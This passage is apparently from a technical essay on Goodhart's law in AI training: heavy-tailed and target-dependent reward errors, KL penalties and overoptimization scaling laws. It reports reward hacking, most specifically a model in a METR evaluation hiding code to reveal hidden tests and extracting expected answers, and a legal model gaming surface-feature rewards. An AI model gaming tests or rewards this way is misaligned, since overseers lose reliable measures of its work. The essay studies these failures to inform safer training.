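Much of this theory assumes that the error is independent of the target, an assumption its own authors doubt. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that more complicated plans probably vary more in their real effects and are also harder to evaluate, while plans that come with a formal proof might be both better and easier to check. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a later post by the same authors, calls independence "the weakest part" of the earlier result. A commenter on the earlier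 post, from 2023, gave the example of an expert judging a research proposal. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to the proposal's quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, which causes an error that doesn't behave like independent noise.

Dependence can be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a target and error that are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When the target has the larger variance,

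E[V | U > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. Take a = 4 and b = 1. For a proxy value of 6, the average target is 4.8 if the two are independent, 4.3 if their covariance is +1, and 6.0 if it is −1. A positive covariance lowers the target because high scores then contain more error, and a negative one raises it because the target has to make up for an error that tends to pull the score down. In all three cases the target keeps rising with the proxy.

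If the error has a larger variance than the target, a strongly negative covariance between them can make the slope negative. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the target in ordinary cases too, so nobody would choose it. When the target and error are jointly normal, the slope is the same everywhere, so the proxy can't work at first and fail later.

To describe such outcomes, Majka and El-Mhamdi sort Goodhart's law by what happens to the target itself as the threshold rises.

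| Form | Correlation among the selected cases | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its highest possible value, or without limit |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Rises to its highest possible value, or without limit |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its highest possible value |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its lowest possible value, or without limit |

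The jointly normal case is benign. "Strong" means something worse here than it did for El-Mhamdi and Hoang. A target that rises and then falls back to its starting average fits their strong form, but only the weak form here.

Light tails protect the target much less when the error's spread varies with the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and exactly 0 otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. They state that the average target returns to 0 as the threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1. The average approaches this limit slowly, reaching 0.36 among cases with U above 5 and 0.57 among those above 10. The highest scores come from large errors, which occur only when V is between −1 and 1, and a case with V = 1 needs a smaller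 error to pass the threshold than one with V = 0. The limit would be 0 if the error's standard deviation were, for instance, 2/(1 + V²), which shrinks smoothly as V moves away from zero.

The correction does not change the main lesson of the example. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every value of V, the average target would be 2 at a proxy value of 10 and would rise without limit as the proxy increased. Removing the error from the best cases caps the target at 1. When they first presented the example, Kwa and Thomas concluded that optimization with light-tailed independent error succeeds "for the wrong reason", because it relies on the proxy overestimating excellent options as much as mediocre ones. If the proxy measures excellent options accurately, overestimated mediocre ones can outscore them.

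Dependence between the error and the target can also push the target below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the target V is never above zero and the error follows a power law whose tail gets heavier as V gets worse. The density falls with an exponent of 5 when V = 0, 4.5 when V = −1 and 4.1 when V = −9. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every value of V, so checking only those two statistics would not reveal the dependence. But as optimization gets stronger, the highest scores come increasingly from the worst cases, whose tails are heaviest, and the average V falls without limit.

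El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less artificial example, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the user has already seen. The designer's measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The highest target value was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured value had a target value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback of this kind, in which an algorithm changes the people it serves, may be a common source of heavy-tailed errors, but they don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence that this happens in practice.

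#### A lighter tail that seems to do more harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi have one result that seems to reverse the whole view. They let V follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and make large errors more likely when V is small. Taken over all cases, the error follows a power law with P(X > x) = (η/x)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. They prove that, for high thresholds m,

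E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹.

The target falls to zero, its lowest possible value, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average target is about 0.0001 if b = 3 and 0.00000001 if b = 5.

This comparison holds the threshold fixed, but the same threshold is much harder to reach when the tail is lighter. With b = 3, one case in 10,000 scores above 100, and with b = 5 only one in 100 million does. In the limit, the average target equals the fraction kept, whatever the tail, so the lighter tail is no worse at equal optimization pressure. Far from the limit, it can be much better. If the optimizer keeps the top one in 10,000 under both distributions, the average target is still 0.0001 with b = 3, but about 4 with b = 5, because many of those high scores still come from a high V. The result does show that dependence can drive the target to its minimum, whereas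 an independent error with the same tail would only return it to its mean.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from this literature that real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so the strong form is plausibly the default. They want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems because no one can locate the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, because that point depends on errors too rare to appear in ordinary data. The claim about the default goes beyond the theorems, which show failure for some distributions and unlimited success for others but don't establish how common each kind is.

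### A causal proxy measured with error

Causal validity does not protect against any of this. In the lender example, suppose that higher income raises the chance of repayment at every income the lender will ever see, so there is no turning point. Applicants' incomes are normally distributed with a mean of $35,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. The lender sees only recorded incomes, and by mistake 1 record in 200 has $500,000 added to it and another 1 in 200 has $500,000 subtracted. This is the ±100 example in dollars. Applicants with recorded incomes above $45,000 actually earn about $44,700 on average, but those with recorded incomes above $55,000 earn about $35,100, hardly more than the average applicant.

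Income still causes repayment for all of these people. The lender mistakenly treated a high recorded income as a high actual income. An experiment wouldn't reveal this mistake. If the lender paid for training that raised some applicants' incomes by $10,000, both their recorded incomes and their repayment would rise on average, since the recording errors cancel out.

The error matters much less when people respond to a rule by changing the cause. An applicant who works extra shifts raises her true and recorded incomes by the same amount, whatever mistake her record already contains. The argument that causal proxies reward improvement therefore still holds when measurement error is independent. The failure comes from selecting existing cases by their scores, which is all that best-of-n sampling does. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce more of the cause, but it also makes an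 answer more common if the reward model has overrated it. If an optimizer can create errors, as an applicant does by forging a payslip, the error is also no longer independent of the target.

Averaging several measurements of the cause delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails, but doubted that evaluations are ever truly independent. If the error's tail falls as 1/x³, averaging 100 independent measurements makes extreme errors about 10,000 times rarer. But the averaged error's tail still falls as 1/x³, so Theorem 5 still applies if the target's tail is light enough.

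A turning point makes the error and the target dependent on each other. In the quadratic example, the straight-line proxy's error keeps growing as the target falls. The theorems that assume independence therefore don't apply, and neither does their guarantee that selection never leaves the target below its starting average. To be confident that a causal proxy will keep working under strong selection, a designer has to know that its effect continues beyond the observed range and that large errors are rare enough and unrelated to the target. An experiment that measures the cause's average effect under ordinary conditions doesn't show either of these things.

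## Whether the errors of real reward signals are heavy-tailed or tied to the target

The theorems show what would follow if errors had a heavy tail or depended on the target. Whether real reward signals have such errors has to be measured, and few measurements exist.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The second sample matters more because a chat model, unlike a random-token generator, is a realistic reference policy.

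One of their tools was the probability plot, which graphs the sorted scores against the values expected from a chosen distribution in a sample of the same size. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits. When the chosen distribution is exponential, a heavy tail makes the line keep getting steeper, and a tail lighter than exponential makes it bend downward.

The other tool was the Hill estimator. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest score and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls as 1/xᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a as k varies. *Best-of-Tails*, a 2026 paper that uses the same estimator, explains that a small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k brings in scores from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold.

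Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. They were more extreme than expected under a normal distribution, and an outlier on the exponential plot suggested a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range but fluctuated elsewhere. A steady 0.20 would mean a heavy tail that falls as 1/x⁵, but Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail.

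The Hill estimator is a weak test for reward models. It is designed for power laws, so it can miss other heavy tails, such as the lognormal, for which the estimate drifts toward zero. It also depends on where zero is, because it uses the ratio of each high score to a cutoff. A score of 8 with a cutoff of 4 gives a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to every score reduces the ratio to 1.3. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score leaves its preferences unchanged. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives in this kind of work and proposes a protocol for diagnosing them.

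Random samples are also likely to miss very rare errors. If one in 100,000 of Llama's texts had an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none. Kwa and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring text by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text they found scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. By the standard formula for best-of-n, returning the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence.

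The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Both reward models are also old and small by current standards. The experiments also measured the reward U, not the error X. A light-tailed reward normally implies a light-tailed error, since a huge error would produce a huge score unless an equally huge target value of the opposite sign cancelled it. But we can't tell from a light-tailed reward whether the errors fall mainly on bad answers.

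### A newer reward model under attack

Later papers mostly agree that reward models have light tails on ordinary text. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) assumes rewards are normally distributed and reports evidence that this is reasonable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for some experiments.

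One of their experiments suggests that results on ordinary text are too reassuring. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to score highly on a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model received the raw tokens of each answer without the question, which let the policy search for token patterns that score well even if they make no sense. Under a KL penalty, extreme scores became more common than in a normal distribution. The answers' scores from a second reward model, which was not used in training, rose at first and then fell.

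This is weaker than a finding of heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with a normal distribution, and even a light-tailed distribution such as the exponential would have looked too extreme by that standard. They also scored outputs from a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model, whereas the theorems concern the scores of the reference policy's outputs. The experiment does show that a reward model can give unusually high scores to outputs that random sampling would rarely produce.

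No comparable measurement has turned up for language models that act as judges, or for the rewards used to train agents on long tasks.

### Rewards with a maximum

Much of the training for reasoning and coding uses a reward of 1 if the answer matches a known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward can't be heavy-tailed, even in the loose sense that applies to reward models, because it never exceeds 1.

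If the target is also 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the error X is +1 when an incorrect answer passes, −1 when a correct answer fails, and 0 otherwise. X can't be independent of the target unless it is always zero, because only incorrect answers can have an error of +1 and only correct answers can have an error of −1. A theorem that assumes independence therefore doesn't apply to an imperfect test of this kind.

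The result depends instead on how answers pass the tests. Suppose a model solves 10% of easy problems properly and gets another 1% past the tests with a trick. If training made every passing answer more common by the same factor until only passing answers remained, about 91% of answers would be proper solutions. On hard problems, where the model solves only 0.1% properly but the trick still works 1% of the time, about 91% would be tricks, even though the errors are the same size in both cases.

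Reward hacking doesn't require large errors with graded rewards either. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximizing a proxy can lead to reward hacking if some bad output scores higher than the best one, even by a small margin. The paper adds that a bad output with a mediocre score can slow training, because the policy may stall near it.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest score among the correct answers with the highest among the incorrect ones. This comparison shows how best-of-n can fail even when scores have light tails. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Their scores are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while the incorrect answers' scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

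| Answers kept | Share of all answers | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Score above 2 | 33% | 76% |
| Score above 4 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Score above 6 | 0.07% | 2% |

Correct answers score higher on average, so moderate selection helps. But strong selection picks almost only incorrect answers, because their scores vary more. If the error were independent of correctness, the scores of correct and incorrect answers would vary equally, and this reversal wouldn't happen.

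Passing these scores through a function that rises smoothly toward a maximum of 1 would remove any heavy tail, but best-of-n would still return the same answer because the order of the answers would not change. The bound does prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove for training with a KL penalty, because that failure requires the expected reward to grow without limit.

"Heavy-tailed" can also mean something different for bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* uses scores U between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − U), which is large when a score is close to the maximum. A high estimate then means many answers score near the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores.

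### Cheating on a pass-or-fail test

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

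| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is probably mostly error, since other benchmark results OpenAI shared led METR to believe the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. Each attempt can be wrong by at most one pass, but the way METR treats these passes changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

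The errors also don't seem to be random. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. We would expect this if a model cheats most on the tasks it is least able to complete honestly. It isn't proof, because some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

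### A legal model that stopped answering

METR's case comes from an evaluation, so it doesn't show how the behavior arose. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) followed a bounded reward through training. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded three surface features: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. Each feature's contribution was capped, so no answer could score above 6. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was correct.

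The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. It used that form on 90.0% of questions before training and 10.9% afterward. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1 even when correct, while the long texts in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

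Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy and a measure of correctness over a moving window. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. Since it was never high, it doesn't show a good proxy breaking down. The measure of correctness also misses most of the damage. It gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses has about the same average as one that never answers. The average implied by the test results fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04, while the share of questions answered correctly fell by 43 percentage points.

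The collapse is partly mechanical. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the verdict at the end. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so responses grew to fill the space and often lacked a verdict. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the collapse is a learned tendency not to answer and how much is text being cut off. They also used a single training run. Either way, the error depended on the target, because the extra words that raised the score crowded out the verdict.

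The METR and legal cases are both examples of gaming, rather than of a causal feature pushed too far. Passing a hidden test doesn't make a model better at programming, and adding citations or legal terms doesn't make a verdict correct. In the legal case, the gaming also did harm as a side effect. The two cases show that a bounded reward can fail through errors tied to the target, but not that a causally valid proxy would fail in the same way.

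### The dispute over which assumption fails

On the forum where Kwa and Thomas first published their theorems, some readers thought that dependence between the error and the target was a likelier source of catastrophe than heavy tails. One pointed out that smiles normally indicate happy people, but would no longer do so in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than people. Another argued that errors could plausibly be independent and additive when small disturbances act on a complex system, but that strong optimization pushes the system out of that range.

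One of the theorems' authors defended treating the error as independent of the target as a rough first model. Some features of a research plan raise its rating by making the plan better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise it without improving the plan. A trick that gets a rater to type in a huge number need not affect the plan's quality. The author expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions.

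If the target and the error are dependent, the average target can also keep rising with the proxy despite heavy tails. A reader suggested elliptical distributions, whose lines of equal probability are ellipses. If the target and the error in such a distribution have equal spread and no correlation, the average target is half the proxy at every value, as in the normal case, even with heavy tails. The author thought this less natural than independence because it would require features that strongly affect both a plan's rating and its quality.

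In a later exchange, one of the theorems' authors expected real errors to be heavy-tailed, more so than the target, and to depend on the target. This was because measures often fail in practice unless people watch and repair them, and because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high scores. The author allowed that errors might stay smaller than the target if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it with new data. On this view, the heavy tail explains why errors become large, but the harm depends on how good or bad the outcomes with large errors are.

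For reward models, the evidence favors dependence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed overoptimization, which shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of the target. Since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared light-tailed, they think dependence explains the overoptimization. They suggest that answers with high error may have features people dislike. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they measured, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too. For pass-or-fail rewards, any error depends on the target by definition.

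The target itself may also be heavy-tailed. The reader in the later exchange expected the target and the error to have similarly heavy tails, and concluded that almost any outcome was possible if the two weren't independent. If they are independent and the target has the heavier tail, strongly optimizing an imperfect proxy could still increase the target. A heavy-tailed target also makes measurements harder to interpret, because a heavy tail in the reward might come from real successes instead of errors.

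Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profit is a sensible reward and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. A developer could limit the reward to a fixed range, as researchers commonly do when training agents on Atari games. But if the trading agent's reward stopped falling at a loss of $10,000, the agent would get the same reward for losing $10 million as for losing $10,000.

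## The view that staying close to a reference policy is enough

Developers can contain errors in a reward by limiting its range. In RLHF, they more often add a KL penalty to the objective to limit how far training moves the model.

### The case for the penalty

Reward models are usually trained on annotators' comparisons of answers from the reference policy or a similar model, so developers can check how accurate the reward model is on answers of that kind. The argument is that if the new policy keeps writing such answers, the reward model should stay about as accurate, and nobody has to know how it behaves on other answers. For a causal proxy, this means raising the cause only within the range where experiments have found that raising it helps.

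*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a formal version of this view. Under the new policy, the average proxy and the average target differ by at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. C is 1 if the new policy's answers have the same distribution as the training data, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. If the error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 3, the average score is wrong by at most 0.15. However, C depends on the chi-squared divergence, not the KL divergence.

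A KL limit gives a similar guarantee when the error is light-tailed. Suppose the error X is normal under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any policy π within K nats of the reference and any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

E[X] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the average error can't exceed σ√(2K). With σ = 0.5 and K = 2, this limit is 1. If training has raised the average proxy by 2.5, the average target must have risen by at least 1.5.

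This is probably the best argument for the penalty, because it holds even if the error depends on the target. But the designer has to know how widely the error varies and that its tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's.

### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective, E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀), is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for U(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

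β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), modern post-training pipelines optimize this kind of objective.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the proxy alone determines which one the best policy favors. Suppose two such answers have proxy scores of 3 and 2, but true values of 1 and 2. According to the formula, with β = 1, the best policy gives the worse answer 2.7 times as often as the better one. Strengthening the penalty by raising β brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below 1.

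Errors of this kind can still cancel out over many answers. Since U = V + X, the weight on each output splits into two factors:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If the target and the error are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after the reweighting. The target then has the distribution it would have had if the developer had optimized V itself with the same β.

If V and X are both standard normal, for example, the average target and the average error are both 1/β, so each is 1 when β = 1 and 2 when β = 0.5. Raising the error wastes half of the KL divergence. At β = 1, the policy is 1 nat from the reference. With a perfect measure, the developer would need only 0.5 nats to get the same average target, and could raise that average to 1.41 with 1 nat.

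Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes this example. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Then, as β falls toward zero, the average target under the best policy never decreases and grows without limit, so there is no overoptimization.

The limit in Theorem 4 requires tails lighter than any exponential, such as the normal's, because the weights must have a finite sum, Z, for every β. This is slightly stricter than the usual definition of light tails. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, Z is finite only when β is above 1. With a standard normal target, the average target approaches 1 as β falls toward 1. At β = 1 or below, there is no best policy because some other policy always scores higher. Keeping only cases above an ever higher threshold gave the same upper limit of 1.

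If the target and the error are dependent, the target's distribution no longer depends on exp(V/β) alone. As 1/β increases, the average target changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy U and the target V among the current policy's outputs. Overoptimization starts when this covariance becomes negative. Checking the proxy on the reference policy's outputs measures the covariance only at the start of training.

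### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues measured when the target starts to fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and took its score as the target. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

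Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score from the reference policy's average. These formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: V = d(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The target returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak in the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning formula.

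The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They don't expect the other formula to hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent normal noise can't make the target fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect. This interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't run an experiment to separate that effect from other kinds of dependence between the error and the target.

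They also trained policies with KL penalties of different sizes. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with a penalty than without one, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They left the penalty out of their other experiments.

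Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows drift from the original policy. They don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

A penalty can prevent a lot of harm even if it only stops training early. But the developer has to choose a penalty that stops the policy near the peak, and finding the peak requires measuring the target. Gao and colleagues could measure it because they had a gold model.

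### How later work changes the picture

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgments as the target. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

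Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the target at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, and how the best distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed target value with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average target by more than

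σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K comes from applying the inequality that limited the error to the target. The other term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of N normal values is typically no more than about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget can't raise this limit.

The model implies that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, they can use about 2.3 more nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

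In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the target, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the growth in the highest gold score almost exactly (R² = 0.992). log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. When they added noise to the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for this proxy. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

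Their theory explains the initial rise and the ceiling but not the decline. The proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected target value given the data, so with more optimization the target value can level off but can't fall. They tested only two methods, best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and a reweighting of sampled answers. Neither trains a policy, so the results don't show how far reinforcement learning can safely go.

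*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that a penalty only stops training early. In most of its RLHF experiments, unrestrained training improved the policy only modestly, while a KL penalty "works decently well". Periodically resetting the reference policy sometimes worked better, and the paper's own method usually worked best.

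However, Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, while the later paper compared the results of whole training runs after tuning the strength of each method. A penalty that only stops the policy early could still beat an unpenalized run that continues past its peak. To test whether the penalty does more, researchers would have to compare it with an unpenalized run stopped at its best point.

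So developers have some guidance on how the budget should grow with data, but no general rule for how far a policy can safely move from the reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists finding the conditions under which proxy optimization remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

### High rewards close to the reference

The limit of σ√(2K) on the average error does not hold if the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

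The proof raises the probability of values above a high level t to c/t, for some constant c, and lowers the probability of all other values slightly to compensate. Values above t average more than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log[c / (t · P(X > t))].

As t increases, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows because values above t were very rare under the reference policy, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t. The divergence from the reference policy therefore goes to zero, while the gain remains.

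For a power law with P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, values above t average 1.5t, so raising their total probability to 1/t increases the mean by about 1.5. The table compares this with shifting a standard normal distribution, the change that raises its mean by a given amount with the least KL divergence.

| Distribution | Change | Rise in the mean | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Probability 1/1,000 above 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
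| Power law | Probability 1/1,000,000 above 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 |
| Power law | Probability 1/10,000 above 1,000,000 | 150 | 0.003 |
| Normal | Shift by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Normal | Shift by 150 | 150 | 11,250 |

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions, for which a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean. As the divergence goes to zero, so does the change in the mean.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from reward distributions to language models. A language model adds one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of each finished text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. So some policy has an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference.

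Such a policy barely improves the target. If the target is standard normal under the reference policy, a divergence of 0.003 nats can change its average by at most about 0.08. With the reward from the third row of the table, the policy would write a wildly overrated answer once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average reward would be 150 higher, and even with β = 1,000 the penalty would subtract only about 3. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. Unlike Theorem 4, the result doesn't require the error to be independent of the target.

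Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find such policies, which are only one family among many with high rewards. They think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the target might then grow too. Training would rarely reach the extreme cases by chance. In the power-law example, the reference policy produces a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10¹⁸ answers, so a training run would have to reach one gradually, through smaller errors.

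They think failure is more likely under two common-sounding precautions. One is to pass the average reward through a function with a maximum. Once the output nears that maximum, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL divergence, which moves it back toward the reference policy and its original target value.

The other precaution is to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, which some developers do by adjusting β during training. Suppose the policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Larger errors need more KL divergence, which the policy can free up by exploiting errors less often or by lowering quality. When the reward already comes mostly from errors, lowering quality reduces the reward less. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the target to end near its starting value, though their argument is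 informal.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, so the theorems may not describe current RLHF, but they do rule out a general guarantee from the penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### A turning point within the budget

The extremal effect can occur even when the tail is light. In the earlier quadratic example, the target was V = 2h − 0.1h², which peaks at h = 10, and the proxy was a line with slope 1.8. Suppose h is normally distributed around 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then normal too, and the best policy under a KL penalty shifts the distribution of h upward without changing its spread.

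If h has standard deviation s under the reference policy, a budget of K nats allows a shift of s√(2K), so the same budget allows a larger shift when h varies more.

| Standard deviation of h | Average h after using 40.5 nats | Average target before | Average target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the smallest spread, the budget runs out before the policy reaches the turning point, so the penalty prevents harm but also prevents some further improvement. With the middle spread, the budget happens to run out exactly at the turning point. With the largest, the policy passes the turning point and loses everything it had gained.

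The reference policy's outputs show the spread of h but not a distant turning point. In the second world described earlier, where the curve becomes a straight line after h = 2, no budget would be too large. A KL penalty depends on how much the policy changes the probabilities of its outputs, and the same change gets the same penalty in both worlds.

In this example, the gain in the target as a function of d = √KL has exactly the form d(a − b·d), which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. A causal feature with a quadratic turning point could therefore produce a curve like theirs. The match doesn't show that such a feature produced their curve, because other kinds of error can also make the target rise and then fall.

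A KL budget helps against the extremal effect only if it is used up before the turning point. A developer who can't measure the target has to guess where that point is, and one who guesses cautiously misses out on improvement whenever the point is further away than the guess.

### Training without the penalty

Developers don't apply the penalty exactly as the theory assumes. Tang and colleagues note that developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers and often clip the log probability ratios to keep training stable. Clipping limits the penalty on the outputs whose probability has risen most, and using more samples doesn't remove the resulting error.

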